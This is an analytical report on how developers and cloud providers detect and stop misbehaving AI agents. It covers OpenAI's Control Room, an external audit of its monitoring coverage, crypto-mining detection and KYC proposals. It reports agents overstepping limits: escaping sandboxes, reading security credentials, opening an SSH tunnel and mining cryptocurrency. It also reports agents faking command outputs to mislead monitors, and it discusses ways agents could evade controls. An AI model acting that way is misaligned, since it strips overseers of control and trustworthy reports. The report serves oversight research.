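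That figure comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test, and OpenAI had tuned its monitors during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the system would produce across its other research. An agent can also mislead monitors about what it does. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained commands or results that the agents had faked, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. However, the agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it would still have had plenty of evidence.

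An extra day of warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody did. OpenAI therefore now requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and on tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. Control Room, its switch for cutting off model output, now does part of this job.

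OpenAI's plan gives its cloud provider no role in detecting or stopping agents. But the secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and OpenAI now advises other organisations to assume that agents may attack the systems meant to control them. If agents disabled a developer's monitoring, the cloud provider would be one of the few parties still able to see unusual activity and shut down the machines.

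## OpenAI's Control Room: a developer's switch on inference

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. One of OpenAI's AI monitors detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The rule OpenAI introduced after July's attack on Hugging Face gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent taking a step every 10 seconds would complete 900 steps in two and a half hours.

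OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which can stop one research job while leaving the others running. Both people and monitoring software can send it commands.

### How a job gets permission to run

A job is any research task that needs output from a model, such as a training experiment, a test or a batch of data processing. It can involve many agents and, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, more than one model.

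ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request for model output. Before producing any output, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model on accelerators, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped and the engine refuses the request.

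Nobody has to find the machines that run the agents' commands. One order also covers every agent instance in the job, so the stop-time formula no longer includes its last term, the time needed to terminate machines one by one.

Any job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case. In other industries, a safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. If one condition in a training run's safety case is that its agents have no internet access, for example, and the monitor detects an agent using an outside service, the person on call can see at once that the run has violated that condition. In July, OpenAI's responders needed hours to connect an alert to the test behind it. But a safety case can be wrong. One written in July would probably have described the test environment as isolated, because OpenAI mistakenly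 believed it was.

### The 35-second delay and the fail-closed rule

Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job because OpenAI caches authorisations. The volume of requests is very large, so the system reuses a recent authorisation for a short time instead of looking up every request. After someone orders a job to stop, it can keep running until the cached authorisation expires. In 35 seconds, an agent taking a step every 10 seconds completes three or four steps, and a fleet of 5,000 such agents completes about 17,500. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

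The 35 seconds start when the order reaches Control Room. If the monitor had been able to send that order itself in September, the stop could have taken well under a minute after the alert. But the monitor doesn't stop every job it flags. The Indian Express reports that whether it does depends on the details and severity of the problem, so OpenAI still has to decide how serious an alert must be before the monitor stops a job on its own.

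OpenAI had applied a gentler version in July to the limited internal use of its model for long tasks. OpenAI explained that the monitor could pause a single session and alert the user, who could resume it if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the user who decides whether to resume also wants the work finished. OpenAI tested the arrangement by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

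Control Room is also fail-closed. If a fault or an attacker takes it down, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. AWS made the opposite choice for its rented machines, but OpenAI can accept the interruption more easily because a training experiment can wait a few hours.

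An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore cut off its own model along with everyone else's. The rule would not help against an agent that took control of the service and kept it running, since the agent could then approve its own requests.

### Why OpenAI put the switch at inference

OpenAI could have required every job to include code that stops it on command. Raj reports that it decided against this because research code is spread across many teams and changes often. A researcher could forget to include the stop code or break it while fixing something else. The inference layer has far fewer, much more uniform routes through it, and a central team can maintain the check there. Agents could also tamper more easily with a job's code because it is closer to them.

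Control Room couldn't stop an agent if a researcher started its model on an engine that doesn't perform the check. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider. July's clean-up showed the need for this search, because it missed a checkpoint at first.

Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI's customers use in their own agents. OpenAI says its infrastructure for serving outside users is more centralised and already has tools for taking down a model. Taking down a model is much blunter than stopping a job, because it cuts off every customer who uses the model. To stop one customer's fleet, OpenAI would instead suspend that customer's access.

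### What keeps running after a stop

After Control Room stops a job, the job's own code keeps running and can keep sending requests, which the engines reject. The code could also register again and request a new identifier, much as autoscaling replaces a terminated machine. The stop therefore lasts only if Control Room rejects the new registration, for instance because someone has also withdrawn approval of the safety case.

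Like any other way of cutting off inference, Control Room cannot affect commands that an agent has already sent, or programs like the one July's agents left on Hugging Face's servers.

An agent might also get help from a different model. The model in the September run had already reached an outside chatbot, and a script left behind in its sandbox could in principle have sent that chatbot questions and run the commands it returned. OpenAI can prevent this by blocking the sandbox's network traffic, but not by refusing its own inference. In the extreme case, agents could copy a model's parameters to machines rented elsewhere, where the copy would never have to check with Control Room. Only the company that owned those machines, or whoever rented them, could shut it down.

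### How much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored

A monitor can trigger a stop only if it covers the misbehaving agent. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined how much of its agents' inference OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. The two evaluators, one from METR and the other from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documentation for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

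Their coverage estimates differ by the route through which agents get model output. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, gives both figures:

| Internal agent traffic | Share eligible for monitoring | Share not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Roughly 75–94% | Roughly 6–25% |
| Codex | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The Responses API is OpenAI's general interface for programs that call its models, and Codex is its coding agent. The evaluators considered the 75–94% range for the Responses API substantially uncertain in both directions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* applies that range to all of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from these models, which overstates the gap because Codex was almost fully covered.

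Even so, if these estimates are right, between one in seventeen and one in four of the requests that agents sent through the Responses API were outside the monitoring system's scope, so a perfect monitor could not have flagged them. Eligible requests were only those within scope, and a monitor can still miss a problem in a transcript it checks.

IT Brief UK reported an earlier claim by OpenAI that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was outside monitoring, mainly in custom or local set-ups. The closest figure in the audit, 0.8% for Codex, is at least eight times as high. Both are small, and OpenAI and the evaluators may have counted differently. The larger monitoring gap was in the Responses API traffic.

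The audit covers the system as it was on or before 21 July, so it doesn't measure what OpenAI has built since. In August, OpenAI extended its new monitoring requirement beyond training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. Astra is a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. At that rate, the company with 1,000 accelerators in the earlier example would need about 200 more for monitoring. A company short of chips therefore has a reason to leave some work unmonitored.

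The public can check little of this. The evaluators wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary and let the company redact sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose such redactions independently. They found weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

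Even less is public about Control Room. CIOL notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system to end a job or how often false alarms have stopped legitimate work. The 35-second maximum is therefore OpenAI's own claim. The number of false alarms will affect where the company sets the threshold for automatic stops. If OpenAI ran 10,000 jobs a day and the monitor wrongly stopped one in a thousand, researchers would lose ten jobs a day and would soon ask for a higher threshold.

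### Compared with a cloud provider's controls

| | OpenAI, through Control Room | A cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One job, including every agent and model in it | One machine if the provider can identify it; otherwise the account |
| Speed after the order | At most 35 seconds, according to OpenAI | No comparable published maximum; a customer needs about 1 to 4 minutes to terminate 5,000 machines in the AWS example |
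| Knowledge of the agents' purpose | The safety case, the agents' commands and their written reasoning | Mostly network traffic, resource use and requests to the control plane |
| Independence from the developer | None | A separate company, but one that the developer pays |
| Coverage | OpenAI's research inference | Any developer's agents on the provider's machines, and the programs they have started |

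Control Room is the better tool for a run like September's. OpenAI knew which training run was involved and could have stopped it without disturbing other research. A cloud provider would have had to notice a small amount of unusual traffic among a huge customer's machines, and might then have had to choose between calling OpenAI and shutting down far more than necessary. Control Room is less precise when only one agent in a large job misbehaves, because stopping the job also stops all the other agents. Shutting down that agent's sandbox would do less damage, though its harness might start another sandbox.

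Knowing an agent's purpose can also make staff slower to act. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that the scanning of their network came from a hacking test, and they let the test continue. A provider that saw only the scanning would have had less reason to excuse it.

OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as a serious alert, whether a safety case is good enough and when a stopped job may resume, even though it loses time and money whenever it stops one. A cloud provider has no training deadline to meet, but it isn't neutral either, because it would be reluctant to cut off one of its largest customers on weak evidence. The provider's controls are technically independent of OpenAI's, though, so if agents took over OpenAI's research systems, including the engines that check with Control Room, the provider could still switch off any of the machines it owned.

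A cloud provider that serves models itself, as AWS does through Bedrock, can refuse a customer's requests at inference just as OpenAI's engines can, wherever the sandboxes are. AWS already checks each Bedrock request against the customer's service control policies. But it has no equivalent of the safety case, so it would know which account a request came from but not what the customer had said the agents were for.

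## How cloud providers have detected abuse and cut off customers

A cloud provider needs a reason to refuse a customer's requests or switch off their machines. Providers were looking for signs of abuse long before anyone ran AI agents, because thieves and spammers also use rented computers. They have the most experience detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

Mining is the computation that creates new units of some digital currencies and verifies transactions. It uses a lot of hardware and electricity, so criminals prefer to do it on someone else's account. Like a runaway fleet of agents, a mining operation can start many machines quickly, and the account's owner may first learn about it from the bill.

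### How providers recognise mining

A cryptocurrency mining program is unusually easy to recognise. It keeps the processor fully busy for as long as it runs. It also usually contacts a mining pool, a service that divides the calculations and the proceeds among miners, and providers keep lists of the pools' addresses. Thieves tend to install publicly available mining programs instead of writing their own, so a scanner can look for known code.

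Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* announced a service that scans a virtual machine's memory for cryptomining code without any software installed inside the machine. The scanner is part of the hypervisor, according to Google Cloud's documentation, so an intruder who takes over the machine shouldn't be able to switch it off from there. It compares the names of running programs, their processor use and fingerprints of memory pages with those of known miners. The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* reported that Google initially left the service off by default to avoid false alarms. Google now turns it on automatically for organisations that buy its premium security package.

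AWS designed its Nitro machines so that its staff can't read customers' memory, and it uses other evidence to detect abuse. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* lists the evidence used by its detection service, GuardDuty: connections to known mining addresses, unusual requests to the control plane and, if the customer turns on an extra feature, reports of the programs running inside a machine.

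Processor load is the weakest signal of abuse, because legitimate work such as a weather simulation keeps a machine just as busy. Google Cloud's guidance suggests that customers label the projects they use for legitimate heavy computing, so that whoever investigates an alert can distinguish that work from abuse.

In 2021, Google published figures on the speed of these attacks. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, intruders had used 86% of 50 recently compromised machines for mining, and in 58% of cases they had downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. Google concluded that people could hardly ever intervene in time and recommended automated responses. The sample was small, and Google may have missed compromised machines that were doing something less conspicuous. Google still presented the 86% as a figure for compromised cloud machines in general when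 it announced the memory scanner.

By 2023 Google was confident enough in its detection to offer customers of its premium security package up to $1 million to cover the costs of unauthorised mining that it failed to detect (Weiss, 2023). To qualify, customers have to follow Google's recommended detection practices. None of the product announcements described so far includes such a guarantee for harmful agents.

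### Ten minutes from break-in to mining

In November 2025 AWS detected thieves using stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency in many customers' accounts. The miners were running within 10 minutes of the thieves gaining access. The thieves first looked up each account's quotas and sent test requests that check permissions without launching anything. They then created 14 autoscaling groups, each set to start 20 machines and allowed to grow to 999, so together the groups could have grown to nearly 14,000 machines. When autoscaling could add no more, the thieves launched machines directly to use up the remaining quota. The quotas only stopped them from running more machines than the account's owner could have run.

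The thieves also turned on termination protection for every machine to slow the clean-up. They created a new user account, apparently to send phishing emails, and a public web address that let anyone run a program in the victim's account. A victim who removed only the miners would have left the new user account and the web address in place.

AWS's engineers found the campaign by noticing similar techniques in several customers' accounts. Only the provider could make this comparison, because each victim could see only its own account. AWS alerted the affected customers and published advice on cleaning up. It treats the use of valid credentials inside an account as the customer's responsibility, and it doesn't report shutting down the machines itself. Customers can set up software to respond automatically to GuardDuty's alerts, but they have to do so before an attack.

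Google's help pages forbid cryptocurrency mining on free trials and require prior written approval for it otherwise. Unapproved mining breaks the rules whether the customer or a thief started it, so Google doesn't have to work out anyone's intentions. Google emails the customer a warning and allows a limited time to fix the problem. A similar rule for agents is hard to imagine because providers sell machines specifically for them.

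### ROME: a mining alert caused by an agent

An AI agent triggered a cryptocurrency mining alert at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built an open-source agent model called ROME, describes the incident. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

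The team states that this was its first signal and that its training measurements had given no warning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) refers more loosely to internal security alarms. Both descriptions fit because the team is affiliated with Alibaba, which owns the cloud it was using. The case is good evidence that a cloud firewall can detect an agent before its developer does, but not that a provider would investigate a customer with no ties to it.

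The alerts showed which servers the traffic came from, when they sent it and what it resembled, but not that an agent was responsible. The team at first suspected a faulty firewall rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its own training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had caused it.

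Those commands had opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address using SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls normally block connections from outside, but the machine had opened this one itself, and someone at the other end could then use it to get into the machine. The agent had also mined cryptocurrency on accelerators meant for training. Neither activity was part of any task it had been given.

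If Alibaba Cloud had had only the firewall's records, the incident would have looked like an ordinary break-in. The company could have replaced the credentials and closed the tunnel, but another might have appeared in the next training run. Shutting down the servers would have stopped the mining without revealing its cause.

The firewall was useful partly because it was separate from the team's own controls. The team's sandbox system can restrict outgoing traffic, so either those restrictions weren't in force or they failed. *Let It Flow* doesn't specify which, and it doesn't report that Alibaba Cloud stopped any of the runs. The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden security traps and examples of how to complete the tasks safely.

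The account is short and comes only from the developers. It gives no date, number of episodes or amount mined. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and rules out the task prompts as the cause, but doesn't discuss whether something the agent read, such as a file in a software repository, might have suggested mining.

### Who gets a warning and who gets suspended

The ROME team could investigate its own agent, but when a customer causes the problem, the provider has to rely on its acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses in the customer's contract. An analyst at the research firm Gartner who once ran an internet provider's abuse department says enforcement depends heavily on the type of contract.

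Many customers click to accept a standard contract after little or no identity checking. Providers treat them as possible fraudsters and may suspend them immediately, often automatically. Larger customers can negotiate their contracts, and providers usually assume their violations are accidental. If one of their machines starts attacking other companies, the provider is likely to assume that someone has hacked it. The provider explains the problem to the customer and offers help, but expects the customer to fix it. Customers with negotiated contracts are often exempt from automatic enforcement, and those on standard contracts may get more leeway as they spend more.

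The analyst explains this patience by saying that "service providers like money". Providers are also patient because their sales teams usually know what a large customer does, and because the negotiated contract may allow more time to correct a breach. As a result, providers are most lenient with the customers who can afford the largest fleets of agents, and are likely to act fastest against new, small accounts, whose quotas already limit the damage.

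Google's suspension of Railway in May 2026 didn't fit this pattern. Railway is a hosting company with more than three million users, and it pays Google an eight-figure sum each year, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). In *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the outage, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) wrote that Google had wrongly suspended Railway's main account in an automated action against many accounts. TechRadar reported that Google was responding to a surge in abuse, particularly mining, and had warned affected users beforehand, but Railway says Google contacted no customers individually before the action. InfoQ (2026) noted that Google had published no explanation for the suspension.

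A provider can cancel a mistaken suspension within minutes, but that doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Railway says Google suspended its account at 22:20 UTC, although Railway's own timeline shows the dashboard failing from 22:11. Google restored access at 22:29, but the machines were still off and their disks unavailable. Railway took until 06:14 the next morning to bring its services back.

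The suspension also affected servers outside Google. Railway's own servers and those it had at AWS kept running, but the list of routes to them came from a system hosted at Google. When saved copies of that list expired, visitors could no longer reach the servers. Closing one account can therefore disrupt a fleet spread over several providers if the fleet depends on something in that account, such as an orchestrator. Agents that didn't depend on it would keep running, as Railway's servers did.

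Railway's customers hadn't broken Google's rules either, but they still lost their websites. Companies that rent out sandboxes for agents may themselves rent machines from a larger cloud provider. If that provider suspended such a company because of one customer's agents, every other customer's agents would stop too.

### Parler, an Israeli military unit and UniSuper

Providers rarely publicise enforcement, so the well-known cases are unusual. In two of the three cases below, a provider deliberately cut off a customer. In the third, Google's software accidentally deleted a customer's system.

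| | Parler, January 2021 | Israeli defence ministry unit, September 2025 | UniSuper, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
| Trigger | Violent posts by Parler's users, and the riot at the US Capitol | A newspaper investigation into mass surveillance | A setting that Google's staff had left blank |
| Contractual ground | Acceptable-use policy | Terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians | None |
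| Time taken | Five days after the riot, following several warnings | About seven weeks after the investigation appeared | One year after the mistake, without warning |
| Scope | The whole site | Specified storage and AI subscriptions | One of several private clouds |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, in which the judge refused to order AWS to restore service | Microsoft reviewed the decision with the ministry | Restoration from backups over several days |

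AWS took Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, offline early on 11 January 2021. Parler sued the same day (Dolmetsch and Day, 2021, *Parler sues Amazon over removal from servers after Capitol riot*). AWS had told Parler several times that its users' posts broke the acceptable-use policy, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. Parler didn't deny this but said it was working on the problem. In court filings, AWS called the suspension a "last resort" and accused Parler of "unwillingness and inability" to remove dangerous posts (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Dead end for Parler*). AWS also cited threats against Amazon's delivery drivers and staff, according to *Amazon's other reason for booting Parler* (Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch, 2021).

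In its reply to the court, Parler (2021) disputed the word "suspension" and argued that the contract required 30 days' notice. If a provider had to give that much notice before acting against a harmful fleet of agents, closing accounts would be almost useless in an emergency. The judge refused to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued, and she rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host such content (order quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*). But she didn't decide Parler's underlying claims, so the ruling gives providers less protection than a final judgment would.

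AWS could read the evidence against Parler because users had posted it publicly, but Microsoft had no such evidence about the Israeli unit. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

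In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company never looked at the ministry's stored data, because it doesn't read customers' content in this type of investigation. It searched its own business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. These contained evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access.

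Microsoft presumably had billing records for the storage all along, but those don't show whether stored data consists of phone calls or satellite images. Journalists had to tell Microsoft what to look for. The company then disabled only the services it considered relevant and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The slow process also gave the unit time to leave. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of later reporting by The Guardian, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to AWS. Microsoft enforced its terms, but doing so may not have interrupted the surveillance. A customer running many agents could move faster, since it may have little to copy beyond the agents' code and notes.

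Google deleted a system belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, by accident, not because of any judgment about the customer. The system was a "private cloud" that hosted part of UniSuper's computing on one of Google's services. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's operators left one field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023. The tool defaulted to a fixed term of one year, and Google's software deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper got no notice, because Google sent notices only when a customer had asked for a deletion.

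UniSuper and Google issued a joint statement on 8 May, about a week into the outage, as Data Center Dynamics reported. UniSuper completed its restoration on 15 May, according to TechSpot. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) argued that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it hadn't kept a backup with another company. But Google said that backups stored in the same region survived, and that the restoration used them along with third-party backup software.

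Google has since removed the tool and corrected the deletion process. It says its usual safeguards include advance notice, human involvement and "soft delete", which keeps deleted material recoverable for a time. These protections are sensible for a pension fund, but some would make it harder to stop a dangerous fleet of agents, since advance notice gives the owner or the agents time to move the fleet elsewhere. A provider could still act without notice and preserve the data, so that a customer cut off by mistake would lose some hours of work but keep its files.

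### What carries over from mining to agents

Some of the signs that expose cryptocurrency miners would also expose AI agents running in a stolen account. A thief who wants to run agents is likely to sign in from an unusual place, look up the account's quotas and start far more machines than the owner normally does. The provider may also see the same pattern in several accounts. These signs result from the theft, so they appear whatever the thief plans to run, but not when a customer misuses its own account.

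The signs of cryptocurrency mining itself are much less useful for detecting agents, because an agent's processor load and network connections can look like those of ordinary software. A memory scanner could probably recognise a popular agent harness, but legitimate companies use the same one. Even if a provider could infer from usage data that a customer was running agents, it would not know whether the agents were doing harm.

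We can't tell from ROME how often providers would notice such agents, because it did things that firewalls already check for. An agent that copied files to a permitted storage service might not have triggered an alert. We hear about the agents that providers or developers catch, and these probably behave more like traditional malware than the ones nobody notices.

Stolen keys for AI services are also hard to detect, because a request made with one looks much like a request from the paying customer. Unusual volume may reveal the theft, but a growing company's volume also rises. Attackers who broke into Railway's build system later in 2026 took customers' keys and ran up about $740,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

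False alarms are a bigger problem when the signals are weak. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them run harmful fleets of agents. A detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other accounts. Even this low error rate produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only one in twelve flagged accounts is harmful. If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would wrongly cut off about 1,000 customers, as happened to Railway, with varying amounts of disruption. If its staff spent an hour reviewing each case first, the reviews would take 27 people a working week, and the harmful fleets would keep running in the meantime.

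While it investigates, a provider could freeze an account's quotas so that a suspicious fleet can't grow, or block the account's connections to the company that complained. Either would harm an innocent customer less than a suspension, though a block could still interrupt legitimate work.

Written agreements could also reduce false alarms. The Gartner analyst mentions security companies that attack clients' systems at the clients' request, and that may ask a cloud provider to confirm in the contract that this is allowed. Such a clause would serve some of the same purpose as OpenAI's safety cases, but it could also lead the provider to dismiss a real attack as a test.

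## Proposals to make cloud providers check customers and enforce AI rules

In most of these cases, the provider decided what to look for and whether to act. Some researchers want governments to give providers formal duties instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud providers to banks, which have to verify customers' identities, keep records and stop illicit payments.

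Governments had begun to require AI developers to report their largest training runs, but had few ways to check the reports. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer has its own record of how much computing the developer used. Each provider usually serves several developers, so a regulator could work through a small number of providers. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for these providers.

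| Role | What the provider does | How feasible the authors consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps general information about customers and how much computing they use | Highly feasible, because providers already do it |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared | Likely feasible for identity, type of work and amount of computing, but not for details of code or data |
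| Enforcer | Restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for whole accounts, but not yet for a particular model |

An enforcer has milder options than closing an account. It could stop one workload, give the customer fewer chips, or withhold chips until the customer shows it has the required approval. The proposal also includes a way for customers to appeal.

One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. But they concede that a provider can't yet single out a model without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider would instead have to find and close the account in which the system was running.

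### How usage data can reveal a training run

For billing and maintenance, providers track how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data moves between them. Some also record how busy each chip is.

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could use this data for workload classification, or working out what kind of job a customer is running. A very large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of accelerators stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, while little data goes to or from the internet. A service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with the internet, and its load rises and falls with demand.

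The provider would start by listing the hardware it offers that is powerful enough for such a run. It would then measure known jobs on that hardware and use the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they wanted the hardware for, and the provider would investigate if measurements of their jobs didn't match.

The evidence that this works is promising but limited. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs that used ten different model designs. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. Customers could also disguise a training run, though the lost efficiency would be expensive when the run costs tens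 of millions of dollars.

The provider can also estimate how much computing a job used, which the authors call compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

C = n · p · u · t

C is the number of operations, n the number of accelerators, p the maximum operations each can perform per second, u the share of that maximum actually used, and t the time in seconds. The provider knows n, p and t from its own records. It can assume a value for u, or estimate it from power use and from counters built into the chips.

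A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Very few customers can rent that many, so a provider could examine those customers closely and not check the others.

### One training run and 10,000 sandboxes

The proposal is much harder to apply to agents. Suppose a customer runs 10,000 agents, spread evenly over ten accounts at three providers, and each agent has a sandbox with 2 virtual processors. In the earlier AWS example, one accelerator could serve 100 agents, so this fleet needs about 100 accelerators.

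| | Large training run | Fleet of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 60,000 | About 100, or none in the customer's accounts if it buys inference from a developer |
| Accounts | One | Ten, each with 1,000 sandboxes |
| Network traffic | Heavy between machines, light to the internet | Light between sandboxes, frequent to the model and outside services |
| Accelerator time over 90 days | 129.6 million hours | 216,000 hours |
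| What the usage data suggests | Training on a very large scale | Ordinary software, perhaps with some inference |

The training run uses 600 times as much accelerator time, which the fleet would take about 148 years to use. A regulator could lower the threshold enough to include 100 accelerators, but the threshold would then also include many universities and ordinary companies, and the provider could no longer concentrate on a few customers.

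Splitting the work also slows a fleet of agents much less than it slows a training run. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to hide a large training run this way. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were just above what current models need, the developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers. Training also works best when the chips are close together, because they exchange so much data. Agents working on separate tasks hardly need to communicate, so a customer can divide them among ten accounts with almost no loss of speed.

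Under one proposal, providers could share information to detect training runs split between them. To find a fleet of agents split across providers, they would have to compare records on far more customers. They would also need a reason to connect the accounts, such as a shared owner or payment method.

Heim and colleagues discuss models in use as well as in training. They note that the amount of computing used for inference indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. They also suggest that future rules could take account of a system's internet access and its ability to act with little supervision, but they leave the details to further research.

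Record keeping is easier to apply to agents. If an attack on a company comes from a sandbox, the provider can use its records to find the account that rented the sandbox. But the account holder may not be responsible. In July 2026, records of the container on Modal would have led investigators to the customer whose application OpenAI's agents had taken over. Investigators would then have needed that customer's logs to trace the agents back to OpenAI.

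Customer declarations could also help, as safety cases do at OpenAI. A provider could ask anyone starting a large fleet of agents how many there will be, what they are for and which outside services they need, then question the customer if the fleet's activity departed from the declaration.

### Know-your-customer checks and the US rule

A provider can connect several accounts to one owner only if it knows who its customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting banks' identity checks for cloud providers. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips.

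The proposed checks would apply above a threshold of total computing, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim preferred this to relying only on export controls because a provider can cut off rented access at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip.

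Their scheme covered model development and explicitly excluded large-scale inference. But in a footnote they considered an AI agent that tries to acquire computers, for example to copy itself. They wanted providers to make sure whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would cover all foreign customers of US cloud providers, including those on free trials, however little computing they used, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Before opening an account, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. If the provider couldn't establish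 who a customer was, it could refuse, restrict or more closely monitor the account.

Once a provider established that a customer and its owners were American, the rest of the proposed rule wouldn't apply to that account, so an American company could run any number of agents without further checks. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The proposal defined training as a process by which a model learns from data, so running agents on a finished model wouldn't trigger a report.

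Industry groups and civil-liberties advocates objected to the rule. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover almost any online service that accepts user input. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) said the government had published little evidence about the threat or how the rule would reduce it. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* pointed out that providers would have to ask Americans for proof of their status too. It also argued that the reports on foreign customers would contain details that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, bars providers from giving the government without a subpoena or similar legal order.

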